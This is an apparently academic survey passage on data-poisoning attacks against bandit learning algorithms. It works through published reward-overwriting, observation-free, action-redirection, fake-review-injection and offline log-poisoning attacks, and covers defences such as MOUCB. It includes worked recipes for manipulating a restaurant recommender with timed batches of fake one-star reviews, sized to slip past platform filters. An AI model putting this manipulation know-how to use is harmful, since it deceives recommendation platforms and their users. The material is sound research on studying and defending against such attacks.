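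The attacker has to see which arm the learner pulled. It doesn't need to know the true means, the learner's algorithm or even the reward it is overwriting. From the learner's point of view every competitor now has a mean of 0, and the target is the best arm by a margin of $\mu_K$. A learner whose regret is at most of order $\sum_i \log T/\Delta_i$ will then pull the competitors at most of order

$$\frac{(K-1)\log T}{\mu_K^2}$$

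times in expectation. That is also a bound on the summed changes, because no change exceeds 1. So the finding of Liu and Shroff that no good learner is immune still holds when every false reward is valid, and the cost is still logarithmic.

In the restaurant example, the attacker overwrites about 250 of a million ratings. Under the formula above, the attack's cost rises with the number of pulls, and this attack keeps pulls to the fewest the floor allows. So no attack on UCB that leaves the target's ratings alone can cost much less.

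Rangi and colleagues object that the attack pulls rewards down "too much". They prove that a gentler version, which subtracts about twice a competitor's estimated gap to the target, also works. The number of false ratings then depends on the smallest gap between a competitor and the target instead of on $\mu_K$. In the restaurant example, this is worse for the attacker. Restaurants 1 and 2 would seem to average 0.2 and 0.3, UCB would pull them about 345 and 777 times, and the changes would add up to about 520 if every rating had room for the full subtraction. The gentler version might still be better for an attacker who fears an audit, because an unbroken run of 125 one-star ratings for a restaurant whose real customers give it 4.2 stars on average will pass a check for valid values, but a person glancing at the page would notice it.

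### Can an attacker manage with less?

To succeed against UCB, an attacker needs total changes to the feedback that grow at least roughly as fast as $\log T$. Rangi and colleagues prove that if the changes add up to no more than $(\log T)^{1-\epsilon}$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$, UCB's regret stays sublinear. They count an attack as successful if it makes regret grow in proportion to $T$, which is a weaker requirement than making the learner pull the target arm in nearly every round. Since no change can exceed 1, the attacker also needs at least order $\log T$ separate changes.

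The proof rests on a property of UCB called conservativeness. UCB pulls each arm at least $\log(t/2)$ times by round $t$, even if an adversary chooses every reward the learner receives, as long as the rewards are between 0 and 1. This holds with certainty once $t/(\log t)^2$ reaches $36K^2$, where $K$ is the number of arms. For three arms, that happens at about round 36,000. The best arm therefore has at least $\log(T/2)$ recorded rewards by round $T$. Changes that add up to $(\log T)^{1-\epsilon}$ can shift the average of that many rewards by only about $(\log T)^{-\epsilon}$, which tends to zero. The argument fails without a lower bound on rewards, because one reward of $-7.5$ can outweigh everything else the learner has recorded.

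The result concerns very long runs. At a million rounds, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the budget is 3.7 and the guaranteed number of pulls is about 13, so the attacker could still shift the average by 0.28, almost the whole gap between restaurants 1 and 3. The guaranteed count is pessimistic, because the UCB in this proof uses the bonus $\sqrt{8\log t/N}$, which is almost twice as wide as the one above. By the floor argument, it would pull an arm recorded at 0 about 110 times in a million rounds, even if the other arm had a perfect record.

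The lower bound also applies only to UCB. It implies that an attack meant to work on all learners with logarithmic regret needs corruption of at least order $\log T$, but less might be enough against some other learner.

### Attacking without seeing the pulls

All of these attackers watch the learner and act after each pull. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack that works without observing the learner. They use the *corruption model*, in which the environment draws a reward for every arm in each round, and the attacker can replace any of these rewards with other values between 0 and 1 before seeing which arm the learner pulls. The learner then receives the pulled arm's reward, including any change the attacker made. Most papers on robust bandit algorithms assume this model, but Xu and colleagues knew of no earlier attack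 designed for it.

The attack cost here is the number of rounds in which the attacker alters at least one reward, even if the learner never receives it. The earlier attacks would have an attack cost of nearly $T$ against a learner that randomises, because an attacker who can't see the pull would have to falsify the competing arms' rewards in every round in case the learner pulled one of them. UCB makes no random choices, so an attacker who has seen the history can calculate its next pull.

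The attack has three phases:

1. For $m_1$ rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0, including the target's.
2. For $m_2$ rounds, it sets the target's reward to 1 and every other reward to 0.
3. It stops, and the learner receives genuine rewards for the rest of the run.

The first phase makes the target look as bad as the other arms, so the learner spreads its pulls evenly and collects many zeros for each arm. If the target looked good from the start, the learner would switch to it before recording enough zeros for the competitors, and their bonuses would soon lead it to pull them again. The second phase repairs the target's average.

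Xu and colleagues tried this attack on two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8, the second being the target, over 50,000 rounds. Against UCB they used $m_1 = 34$ and $m_2 = 66$. Their version of UCB has the bonus $\sqrt{\log T/N}$, so by the floor argument each arm needs $\log T/\mu_K^2 = 16.9$ pulls at zero, or 34 for the two. The 66 top rewards then raise the target's average to about 0.8, its true mean, and genuine rewards keep it there. After those 100 rounds, 0.2 percent of the run, UCB almost never pulled the better arm. The same settings worked against Thompson sampling, while attacking ε-greedy took 150 rounds of each phase.

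The restaurant owner's attack would be longer, because the target's mean is lower and the UCB used above has a wider bonus. It would take about 375 rounds of one-star ratings for every restaurant, then about 125 rounds of five-star ratings for restaurant 3. The changes to the ratings the learner receives would total roughly 310, less than twice the 186 for an attacker who, unlike this one, sees every pull. The harder requirement is to control all the feedback in the first 500 rounds, because 125 one-star ratings barely move restaurant 1's average once it has tens of thousands of genuine ratings.

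The proven costs, each with a failure probability that shrinks like $1/T$ for a fixed number of arms, are:

- For UCB, order $K\log T/\mu_K^2$ rounds.
- For Thompson sampling with yes-or-no rewards, the same order.
- For ε-greedy with a fixed exploration probability $\epsilon$, order $T\epsilon/\mu_K + K$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The figure for ε-greedy is larger because the attacker has to offset the algorithm's later exploration in advance. If restaurant 1 will get $m$ exploratory pulls over the whole run, with an average reward of 0.8, the attacker must first plant at least $0.6m$ zeros to keep that restaurant's average below the target's 0.5. With $\epsilon = T^{-1/3}$, the attacker has to alter rewards in about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, which is 10,000 when $T$ is a million.

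### Which learners are vulnerable

These three learners belong to a class that Xu and colleagues call *mean-based*. A mean-based learner chooses using only each arm's average reward and number of pulls. A higher average never makes the learner less likely to pull an arm, and if an arm's average is below the leader's, more pulls never make the learner more likely to choose it. The learner treats error in an average as noise that shrinks with more observations. It cannot represent a bias planted early on, and its confidence in the biased average grows as false observations accumulate.

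Xu and colleagues prove that every mean-based learner with sublinear regret on honest data suffers linear regret on some problem when an attacker corrupts $o(T)$ rounds. The proof compares a run with the full attack, a run with false rewards only in the first few rounds, and a run with no attack. To do well in the second run, the learner must switch to an arm whose rewards improve after a bad start, so under the full attack it switches to the target in phase two. To do well without an attack, it must rarely return to an arm with a long record of low rewards, so under the full attack it rarely pulls the best arm in phase three. A learner that does well in both of these runs therefore has linear regret under the full attack. This general result establishes only that each learner has at least one such problem. The finding that the attacker can steer the learner to a chosen target comes from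 the separate analyses of UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy.

Exp3, the randomised algorithm for adversarial bandits, isn't mean-based, and Xu and colleagues point out that it withstands this attack. Its guarantee covers any rewards fixed before the pull, and corrupting $o(T)$ rounds can add at most $o(T)$ to its regret. The guarantee no longer protects it if the attacker sees the pull before altering the reward. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), such an attacker can make any adversarial-bandit algorithm with sublinear regret choose a target arm in all but $o(T)$ rounds, while changing the rewards by a total of only $o(T)$. The designer of a real system may not control whether the attacker acts before or after the pull.

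The basic attack also assumes that the attacker knows the true means, which determine the phase lengths. In a second version, the attacker prolongs phase one while it estimates the target's mean from genuine rewards. It stops estimating once it has a lower bound that, with high probability, lies between half the true mean and the true mean, and uses that bound to set the phase lengths. The attack cost against UCB keeps the same order. As written, the stopping rule uses the number of times the learner has pulled the target, which an attacker who can't see the pulls wouldn't know. But in this model every arm has a genuine reward in every round, so the attacker could average the target's genuine rewards instead.

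### A target near the floor

The total alteration needed to hold competitors at the floor grows as $1/(\mu_K - r_{\min})^2$, so promoting a very bad target takes a very large amount. The table shows how often UCB pulls each of two competitors in a million rounds when all their recorded rewards are 0. The counts account for the target's own exploration bonus, which matters in the lower rows.

| Target's true mean | Pulls of each competitor | Share of rounds left for the target |
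|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 116,000 | 77% |
| 0 | 333,000 | 33% |

In the last row, the attacker has lowered the competitors' rewards as far as it can, but all three arms now appear equally worthless, so the learner divides its time among them. This is why Xu and colleagues claim full control over the learner only when the target's mean isn't too small. The condition matters in practice because click rates can be low. An advertisement that one visitor in a hundred clicks has a mean of 0.01. However, its clicks are also less noisy than $\sigma = 0.5$ implies, and a learner tuned to that lower noise would be easier to attack.

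Raising the target's rewards helps the attacker somewhat, but genuine rewards soon dilute the effect. Keeping the target's average 0.1 above its true mean until round $T$ takes about $0.1T$ of added reward. A smaller lift takes less, but the attacker must then lower the competitors' rewards further. *Beyond Reward Suppression* proves that the right combination of raising and lowering can still succeed at sublinear attack cost when the attacker plants records in advance. A target at the floor therefore defeats attacks that only lower the competitors' rewards, but not every valid attack.

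### Redirecting the pull

An attacker can also redirect the learner's pulls instead of altering the rewards, as Guanlin Liu and Lifeng Lai describe in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*. Whenever the learner picks a competing arm, an attacker who knows the arms' means switches the pull to the worst arm, so the worst arm's true mean replaces $r_{\min}$ in the floor argument.

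In the restaurant example, the owner of restaurant 2 can carry out this attack. Whenever the app tries to send a user to restaurant 1, the owner sends them to restaurant 3 instead, and the app attributes the disappointing meal to restaurant 1. Restaurant 1 then seems to average 0.5, compared with 0.7 for restaurant 2, and UCB stops choosing restaurant 1 after about 780 redirected users in a million rounds.

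An attacker who doesn't know the means has to find the worst arm while the attack is running. Liu and Lai turn UCB's rule upside down for this. The attacker keeps an average $\hat\mu_j^0$ of the rewards that arm $j$ really produced and a count $N_j^0$ of its real pulls, and substitutes the arm with the smallest value of

$$\hat\mu_j^0 - \beta(N_j^0),$$

where $\beta$ is the usual confidence radius. An arm that the attacker has hardly tried gets the benefit of the doubt, in that it might turn out to be terrible. With high probability the attacker substitutes any arm other than the worst only order $\log T$ times, and the total number of redirected pulls is also of order $\log T$. The constant grows quickly as the target's lead over the worst arm shrinks. In simulations with ten arms and ten million rounds, the attack made UCB choose an arm with a mean of 0.2 almost all the time, even though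 eight arms were better and only one, with a mean of 0.1, was worse.

The owner of restaurant 3 can't use this attack, because no other restaurant is worse. Liu and Lai prove that, with a logarithmic number of redirected pulls, no attacker can make UCB pull the worst arm in more than $T - O(T^\alpha)$ rounds, for any $\alpha$ below $9/(64K)$. This result is weak, because for three arms $\alpha$ is less than 0.047, and a million raised to the power 0.047 is about 2. The floor argument suggests a much stronger limit, where the learner divides its time evenly, as in the last row of the table above.

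### A learner that allows for redirected pulls

Liu and Lai also give a defence called MOUCB ("maximum offset" UCB). The learner must know an upper limit $M$ on the number of redirected pulls. If an arm has $N$ recorded rewards, at most $M$ of them came from other arms. The expected value of each of those differs from the arm's true mean by at most $D$, the difference between the best and worst true means. So redirection can move the arm's average by at most $MD/N$.

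The learner doesn't know $D$ and has to bound it. It first pulls every arm $2M$ times, so that redirection can hide at most half of the difference between the best and worst arms. With high probability, $D$ is then at most twice the largest difference between any two recorded averages, after an allowance for noise. From there on the learner pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \beta'(N_i) + \frac{2M}{N_i}\max_{j,k}\left\{\hat\mu_j - \hat\mu_k + \beta'(N_j) + \beta'(N_k)\right\},$$

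where $\beta'$ is a wider confidence radius that covers rewards from a mixture of arms. The last term is the largest amount by which an attacker could have dragged the arm down. An arm with few pulls gets a large allowance, so the learner goes back to it until the false rewards no longer matter.

The regret of MOUCB is at most of order $\max\{\log T, M\}$. MOUCB therefore keeps logarithmic regret when $M$ is of order $\log T$, which is enough for an attacker to control UCB. Liu and Lai simulated ten arms over ten million rounds, with at most 2,000 redirected pulls and $M = 3{,}000$. Even against an attacker who knew the true means, MOUCB pulled the best arm nearly as often as UCB does without an attack.

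MOUCB's protection adds regret that the count of pulls does not show. Pulling each of the ten arms 6,000 times at the start adds about 27,000 in regret with the means used in the simulation. Without an attack, plain UCB's regret over the whole run would be only about 40 by the rough formula, if the noise was 0.1 as in the other simulations. Under attack, it would be nearly 4 million, since the target's mean was 0.4 below the best. MOUCB is therefore a good choice for a designer who expects an attack and can put a believable limit on its size. If $M$ is too high, the learner wastes pulls in proportion, and if the attacker redirects more than $M$ pulls, the guarantee no longer applies.

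## How can fake but valid records steer a running learner?

The attackers in the last section all worked between the environment and the learner, where they could overwrite a reward or redirect a pull. Someone with a few hundred fake accounts can do neither, but can post a review of any restaurant at any time. Zeng and colleagues call their threat model for this kind of attacker *fake data injection*.

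### The model and its two costs

In this model, genuine rewards reach the learner unchanged. In any round, the attacker may add a batch of fake records, each consisting of an arm and a reward. The reward must lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the lowest and highest values a user could enter. The learner processes these records one at a time, as if it had pulled the arms itself. Each record updates the arm's average reward and adds one to both the arm's count and the round counter, so $T$ includes the fake records.

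The attack has two costs. One is the number of fake records, $N^F(T)$, which reflects the accounts and effort the attacker needs. The other adds up how far each fake reward $r_s^F$ lies from the true mean of the arm $a_s^F$ it names:

$$C^F(T) = \sum_{s=1}^{N^F(T)} \left|r_s^F - \mu_{a_s^F}\right| .$$

This second cost allows comparison with earlier attacks, which counted the total size of the changes. A successful attack must keep both costs at $o(T)$, and only genuine pulls of the target arm count towards its success.

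The attacker tracks the learner's averages and counts during the run and chooses when to post fake records. An attacker who can plant records only before the learner starts can't do either. The model also allows fake high ratings for the target, but the attacks don't use them because genuine ratings would soon dilute their effect.

### Why a suppressed arm stays suppressed

The attacks rely on a lemma about UCB. Let $\delta_0 > 0$ be a number the attacker chooses, unrelated to the failure probability $\delta$, and define a ceiling

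$$\hat\ell_K(t) = \hat\mu_K(t) - 2\beta(N_K(t)) - 3\sigma\delta_0 .$$

If competitor $i$'s recorded average is at or below this ceiling in round $t$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, UCB won't pull it again until at least round $\exp(N_i(t)\,\delta_0^2)$. The proof has four steps:

1. The two $\beta$ terms allow for error in the target's average now and later. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that average therefore never falls below $\hat\mu_K(t) - 2\beta(N_K(t))$.
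2. As long as UCB doesn't pull the competitor, its average and count stay fixed. The only part of its index that changes is $\log t$, inside the bonus.
3. Before round $\exp(N_i\delta_0^2)$, $\log t$ is less than $N_i\delta_0^2$, so the bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$ is less than $3\sigma\delta_0$.
4. The competitor's index is then below $\hat\mu_K(t) - 2\beta(N_K(t))$. By step 1, the target's average is at least that high, and its index is higher still. UCB pulls some other arm, the competitor's record stays fixed for another round, and the argument repeats.

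If the competitor has at least $\log T/\delta_0^2$ records when its average falls to the ceiling, UCB does not choose it again for the rest of the run. Jun and colleagues used the same ceiling, with their extra margin $\Delta_0$ written here as $3\sigma\delta_0$. Their attacker could bring the average down to it with a single enormous change, but a fake reviewer has to do so with one-star ratings.

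### How many fake records does it take?

The basic attack is called *Simultaneous Injection*. The attacker waits until a competitor has $m = \lceil \log T/\delta_0^2\rceil$ recorded ratings and then posts the whole batch at once, all with the lowest valid value. After $n$ fake ratings the competitor's average is

$$\frac{m\hat\mu_i + n\,r_{\min}}{m+n} .$$

Requiring this to be at most $\hat\ell_K$ and solving for $n$ gives the batch size:

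$$n_i = \left\lceil m\,\frac{\hat\mu_i - \hat\ell_K}{\hat\ell_K - r_{\min}}\right\rceil .$$

The genuine ratings lie on average $\hat\mu_i - \hat\ell_K$ above the ceiling, and each fake one lies $\hat\ell_K - r_{\min}$ below it. The fake ratings have to balance the genuine ones. If the ceiling is only just above the lowest valid value, each fake rating offsets very little, so the attacker needs a huge number of them.

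For example, suppose an app has ten restaurants, and this time the ratings stay on the scale from one to five stars. The target's true mean is 3, and each of the nine competitors has a true mean of 4. The noise is $\sigma = 0.5$ stars, $\delta = 0.05$, $\delta_0 = 0.2$ and $T$ is a million. The attacker waits until a competitor has 346 ratings, and the margin $3\sigma\delta_0$ is 0.3 stars. With averages that sit exactly on the true means, the batch size depends on how often the learner has already pulled the target:

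| Genuine pulls of the target | $\beta(N_K)$ | Ceiling (stars) | Fake one-star ratings per competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.861 | 0.98 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 0.745 | 1.21 | 4,588 |
| 12 | 0.691 | 1.32 | 2,918 |
| 100 | 0.280 | 2.14 | 565 |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 2.50 | 347 |

In the last row, the 347 ratings are each 3 stars below the competitor's true mean, so they add 1,041 to $C^F$. A single fake rating of minus 517 stars would have the same effect on the average and add only 521 to $C^F$, but any rating form would reject it. Zeng and colleagues use this one-record version, *Least Injection*, as a baseline.

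A UCB learner left alone would not produce the last row, because it pulls an arm one star worse than the best only about 31 times in a million rounds. The row would apply only to a target that had already collected ratings in some other way. When the nine competitors reach 346 ratings each, at about round 3,100, the target has about 12. The attacker then needs about 2,900 fake ratings per competitor, or 26,000 in all, which is 2.6 percent of the horizon.

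Most of those 2,900 ratings are needed because the attacker is uncertain about the target. An owner who knew that the true mean was 3 would need 683 ratings, because only future errors would matter and one of the two $\beta$ terms could be dropped. If the target's average stayed at 3, about 240 ratings would keep UCB from choosing the competitor for a million rounds.

Waiting for 346 genuine ratings also increases the number of fake ratings needed, because they have to outweigh all the genuine ones. The attack waits to make sure the competitor's record is large enough, but fake ratings enlarge the record just as genuine ones do. After a batch of 347 fake ratings, the competitor has 693 ratings, and by the lemma UCB doesn't choose it again until about round $10^{12}$. If the attacker instead posted immediately after the competitor's first four-star rating, ten one-star ratings would be enough,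 again assuming that the target's average stays near 3.

For a fixed $\delta_0$, both costs of Simultaneous Injection are of order $\log T$. One version of the paper adds that a $\delta_0$ proportional to $\sqrt{\log T}$ would reduce the cost to order $\sqrt{\log T}$, the rate Zuo achieved with unlimited changes. That can't work with a fixed lowest rating, because the margin $3\sigma\delta_0$ has to fit between the target's mean and $r_{\min}$. So $m$ can't be smaller than $9\sigma^2\log T/(\mu_K - r_{\min})^2$. The floor argument gave the same minimum for overwritten rewards. It is only 8 records here, but it grows with $\log T$.

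### When fake records must arrive in batches

Hundreds of one-star reviews in one afternoon could trigger a platform's filters. *Periodic Bounded Injection* therefore limits each batch to $f$ records and waits $R_i$ rounds between batches aimed at the same competitor. The attacker still computes the total number of fake records, $n_i$, when the competitor reaches $m$ ratings, but then spreads them across these batches.

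The pause has to be short enough that UCB doesn't return to the competitor before the next batch. After $c$ batches the competitor has $N_i + fc$ ratings, with an average of

$$\tilde\mu_i(c) = \frac{N_i\hat\mu_i + fc\,r_{\min}}{N_i + fc} .$$

The next batch is due in round $t + c(f+R_i)$. Requiring the competitor's index to be no higher than $\hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K)$ at that point, and solving for the pause, gives

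$$R_i = \min_c\left\{\frac{\exp\!\left(Q_i(c)^2\,(N_i+fc)\right) - t}{c}\right\} - f, \qquad Q_i(c) = \frac{\hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - \tilde\mu_i(c)}{3\sigma} .$$

$Q_i(c)$ measures how far the competitor's average has fallen below the lowest value the target's average could plausibly reach. The minimum runs over all the batches the attacker has planned.

If the attack in the last row of the table, in round 5,000, is limited to 300 records per batch, the first batch brings the competitor's average down to 2.61 stars, and UCB does not choose it again until about round 38,000. The attacker can therefore wait about 32,800 rounds before posting the remaining 47 records. Zeng and colleagues prove the same bounds for this attack as for Simultaneous Injection, because the competitor collects no genuine ratings during the pauses.

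The formula breaks down when batches are small. With a limit of five ratings per batch, the first batch lowers the competitor's average only from 4 to 3.96 stars, still far above the target's. $Q_i(1)$ is negative, but squaring it removes the sign, so the formula gives an extremely long pause after the first batch. UCB would actually return to the competitor almost at once. Around the 46th batch, $Q_i$ passes through zero and the computed pause becomes negative, which is impossible. The paper's proof assumes that the first batch puts the competitor's index below the target's. In this example, that takes at least 293 of the 347 ratings, so the guarantee applies only if the attacker submits most of them in the first batch.

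An attacker with a smaller limit has to keep adding fake ratings as genuine ones arrive instead. Bringing a four-star competitor down even to the level of a three-star target takes one fake one-star rating for every two genuine ratings. While nine equal competitors share the pulls, each gets a genuine rating about every nine rounds, so the attacker would have to post a batch of five for each competitor at least every 90 rounds. That may well be possible, but the lemma about pauses doesn't cover it, and the number of fake ratings needed depends on how quickly the platform lets the attacker post.

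The pause in the formula is also the longest the attacker can safely take. If a platform imposes a minimum interval between reviews that is longer than $R_i$, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Thompson sampling, ε-greedy and other learners

For Thompson sampling, the attacker has to allow for unlucky draws as well as unlucky ratings. The competitor's draw may come out high in the same round in which the target's comes out low. Zeng and colleagues replace the margin $3\sigma\delta_0$ with

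$$\kappa_i = \sqrt{2\log\frac{\pi^2K}{3\delta} + 4N_i\delta_0^2}\;\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_K}}\right),$$

which covers the largest combined error that the two draws are likely to make up to round $\exp(N_i\delta_0^2)$. The rest of the proof follows the one for UCB, and the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. In the star example with 1,000 pulls of the target, $\kappa_i$ is 0.71 stars instead of 0.3, and the batch grows from 347 to 604. With ten pulls of the target, the ceiling falls below one star and the attack is impossible.

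To cover more algorithms, the paper defines a class of *suppression-bounded* learners. If arm $i$'s recorded average stays below that of the apparently best arm from round $t$ to the end of the run, such a learner pulls arm $i$ at most $B_i$ more times, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every learner satisfies this definition if $B_i$ can be as large as $T$, so it is useful only when $B_i$ is $o(T)$.

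The attacker has to prepare for those later pulls, because each one brings a genuine rating that pulls the competitor's average back up. Let $U_i$ be the competitor's average genuine reward plus $2\beta$, and let $L_K$ be the target's minus $2\beta$. If the fake records all have a value $a$ below $L_K$, a sufficient number of them is

$$n_i > \frac{U_i - L_K}{L_K - a}\,\left(N_i^0 + B_i\right),$$

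where $N_i^0$ is the number of genuine ratings so far. This is the same balance as before, with the future genuine ratings added to the existing ones.

For ε-greedy, $B_i$ is easy to calculate. An arm with a lower average gets only exploratory pulls, and if the learner explores in round $s$ with probability $\epsilon_s$, their expected number is $S = \sum_{s>t}\epsilon_s/K$. Allowing for bad luck gives

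$$B_i = S + \sqrt{2S\log(1/\delta)} + \tfrac13\log(1/\delta) .$$

To cover all the competitors at once, the attacker uses $\delta/K$ in place of $\delta$. Suppose the attacker posts in round 10,000, when the competitor has 346 genuine ratings and the target has 1,000. If the exploration probability decays as $100/t$, the learner will pull the competitor at most about 70 more times, and 353 fake one-star ratings suffice. If the probability stays at 0.1, the limit rises to about 10,200 pulls, and the attacker needs about 9,000 fake ratings. The number of fake ratings then grows in proportion to $T$, so the attack no longer meets the definition of success. Xu and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy needed a lot of corruption for the same reason.

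UCB and Thompson sampling fit this framework less neatly. How often they return to an arm depends on how far its average is below the leading arm's, so the attacker has to keep that average lower by a fixed margin. Zeng and colleagues say the separate analyses of these two learners give sharper results.

### What the tests found

Zeng and colleagues tested the attacks on a simulated UCB learner with ten arms, using rewards based on film ratings from MovieLens 25M, a public dataset. Over 100,000 rounds, the simultaneous and periodic attacks both made the learner settle on the target. When the attacker posted the same number of fake records at random times, the learner did not settle on the target.

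The restaurant example shows why random timing fails. If an attacker spreads 347 one-star ratings over a million rounds, a competitor that keeps getting its share of the pulls ends up with about 111,000 genuine ratings, and the fake ones lower its average by less than 0.01 stars. The same 347 ratings have a large effect when the competitor has only 346 genuine ones. But random timing is an easy baseline to beat. An attacker who posts all the fake ratings in the first few hundred rounds would be a harder one.

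In the tests, the periodic attack was limited to five records per batch but did about as well as the simultaneous one, or better. That is surprising given the problem with small batches, unless each film needed only a few fake ratings or the batches arrived quickly enough to outpace the genuine ratings. The paper doesn't give the lowest value a fake rating could take, so the result is hard to check against the formulas.

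The test on Thompson sampling raises a more serious doubt. Its ten arms had mean rewards from 0.9 down to 0.45 in steps of 0.05, and the target had the lowest. Rewards were normally distributed with $\sigma = 0.05$. With $\delta_0 = 1$ and a million rounds, both attacks made the learner choose the target 99.99 percent of the time, using an average of 17.65 fake records. When the same number of fake records were injected at random times, the learner chose the target 0.01 percent of the time.

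That is about two fake records for each of the nine competitors. Under the published rule, each competitor already has 14 ratings when the attacker acts. The attacker would need about 70 fake ratings of zero to bring the nine averages down to the target's 0.45, even without a safety margin. By the formula for $\kappa_i$, the rule also requires a margin that is always more than $2\delta_0$. Here that is 2, twice the range from 0 to 1. Two records could push a competitor's average that far below the target's only if each had a value of about −16 or less.

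So either the simulated attacker posted rewards far below zero, or it followed a different rule from the published one. The paper doesn't state $r_{\min}$ for this test. The test confirms that falsified averages can steer Thompson sampling, as Zuo had already found for unlimited changes, but it doesn't show that a few valid records can. A valid attack probably exists but needs more records. By the rough formula for Thompson sampling, an arm needs about $2\log T/\mu_K^2 = 136$ records with reward 0 before the learner mostly stops choosing it. Nine competing arms would need more than 1,200 records in total, which is still only about 0.1 percent of the run.

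Nor does the test say much about batches, because two records per competitor fit into a single batch of five.

### The stated margin can't hold for ordinary ratings

The main theorems for UCB assume that

$$r_{\min} \le \mu_K - 3\beta(1) - 3\sigma\delta_0 .$$

The radius $\beta(1)$ applies to an arm with a single rating, so under this assumption the attack is feasible even if the learner has only one rating of the target. But with ten arms, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $3\beta(1)$ is about 5.4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target's mean can't be 5.4 above the lowest reward, so the assumption fails for every target. It also fails in the star example, where the target's mean would have to be 5.7 stars above the minimum on a scale that spans only four.

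Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough. The attacker needs only

$$r_{\min} < \hat\mu_K(t) - 2\beta(N_K(t)) - \eta$$

for some fixed $\eta > 0$, and only in the round in which it posts the fake records. By then the learner may have pulled the target often enough for $\beta(N_K)$ to be small. For the batch formula to give a finite number, the attacker must also choose $\delta_0$ so that $3\sigma\delta_0$ fits within $\eta$. In the star example with $\delta_0 = 0.2$, this becomes possible once the target has eight pulls.

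The weaker condition can still be hard to meet. For example, the three restaurants from the earlier sections have means of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, with $\sigma = 0.5$. With $\delta_0 = 0.1$ and a million rounds, the attacker waits until restaurant 1 has 1,382 ratings. By then UCB has pulled restaurant 3 about 100 times, so $2\beta$ is 0.54 and the ceiling is negative. No number of one-star ratings can bring an average below 0. A smaller $\delta_0$ can make the ceiling positive, but the attacker has to wait longer and needs more than 200,000 fake ratings for restaurant 1 alone.

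The star example looks much easier because it assumes less noisy ratings. A noise level of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to 2 stars, and only $\sigma = 2$ is guaranteed to cover all possible ratings between one and five stars. With $\sigma = 1$, the 347 fake ratings in the last row of the table increase to about 700. With $\sigma = 2$, the ceiling is 0.99 stars, which fake ratings can't reach because the minimum is one star.

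None of this protects the three restaurants. If the owner of restaurant 3 posted 127 one-star ratings for each competitor right after that competitor's first genuine rating, UCB would choose neither competitor for a million rounds, as long as restaurant 3's average stayed near 0.5. That takes 254 fake ratings, close to the 250 that an attacker who controlled the feedback channel had to overwrite. The published rule fails in this example because it requires near-certainty while the learner still has few ratings of the target. An attacker who accepts some risk of failure, or who knows the target's mean from its own customers, can do far better than the theorem suggests.

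### Would the learner accept the records?

The learner in this model accepts a rating for a restaurant it never recommended and updates its averages as if it had. Whether a real system would accept such a rating depends on where its data come from. In the large systems that Jun and colleagues describe, the component that matches rewards to recommendations could drop a review with no matching recommendation. A system that learns from a public review page has no such check, since anyone can review any restaurant.

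If the system accepts only solicited feedback, the attacker's fake users have to open the app and wait until it sends them to a competitor, so the attacker can't post hundreds of ratings at a chosen moment. Each fake rating also replaces a genuine one. In the star example, if a share $p$ of the users sent to a competitor are fake and leave one star, the competitor's average settles at $4 - 3p$. To bring this below the target's 3 stars, the attacker needs to control more than a third of those users. That share is hard to sustain on a busy app, but the attacker might need it only in the early rounds, before UCB has collected many genuine ratings.

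For Simultaneous Injection, the attacker also needs to know every arm's current average and number of ratings, the noise level and the horizon. Review sites often publish the averages and counts. An error in guessing the horizon matters little, because the attack depends only on its logarithm. For example, an attacker who guesses ten million rounds instead of one million waits for 403 ratings instead of 346.

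Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their learner processes all feedback without any defence, and they leave filtering, auditing and statistical detection to later work.

### Genuine reviews can undo the attack

Step 2 of the lemma assumes that a suppressed competitor's record stays fixed, which is true if the learner gets ratings only through its own pulls. But on an open review site, people who found the restaurant without the app can also post ratings. The same missing check that allows fake reviews of any restaurant also allows these genuine ones.

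In the last row of the table, the competitor has 346 genuine four-star ratings and 347 fake one-star ratings. Another 348 four-star ratings from walk-in customers would bring its average back to 3 stars. Because of its bonus, UCB would return to the competitor sooner, and its recommendations would then bring in more genuine ratings. To keep the average at the ceiling of 2.5 stars, the attacker has to add roughly one fake rating for every new four-star rating. If walk-in ratings arrive at a steady rate, the number of fake records grows in proportion to $T$, and the attack no longer succeeds in the sense defined above.

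Ratings from before the attack have the same effect. The batch size is proportional to the number of ratings the competitor already has, and the published attack injects its batch as soon as that number reaches $m$. If a competitor had 100,000 genuine four-star ratings, even an attacker who knew the target's mean exactly would need more than 50,000 one-star ratings to lower the competitor's average to the target's. A new restaurant with a dozen ratings is much easier to attack, and so is any restaurant on an app that has just launched.

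## What if fake records can be planted only before deployment?

The attacks so far need access to the learner while it runs, if only for the first few hundred rounds. An attacker can also act earlier against many learners, because they start from a log of past feedback or update nightly from stored feedback. An attacker who can reach the stored data acts once, and the effect must last through any genuine feedback that comes later.

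### Changing rewards in a stored log

Besides the attack on unknown algorithms described earlier, Liu and Shroff studied a news website that collects clicks during the day and updates its bandit algorithm at night. Before the update, the attacker can change any reward in the stored batch but can't add or delete records, so the number of records for each arm stays the same. The attack cost is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one large change counts for more than many small ones with the same total.

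Against UCB, the attacker solves

$$\min_{e}\ \sum_{s=1}^{T} e_s^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_K(T+1) \ge u_i(T+1) + \xi \ \text{ for every competitor } i .$$

$e_s$ is the change to the $s$-th stored reward, $u_i$ is arm $i$'s UCB index after the changes, and $\xi$ is a small margin. The bonuses are fixed because the counts are fixed, so each index is linear in the changes. The problem is therefore convex, and standard software solves it quickly. If rewards can take any value, a solution always exists, because the attacker can lower the competitors' rewards as far as needed. For ε-greedy, the arms' averages replace the indices. For Thompson sampling, the attacker limits the probability that any competitor's next draw beats the target's, and the problem stays convex.

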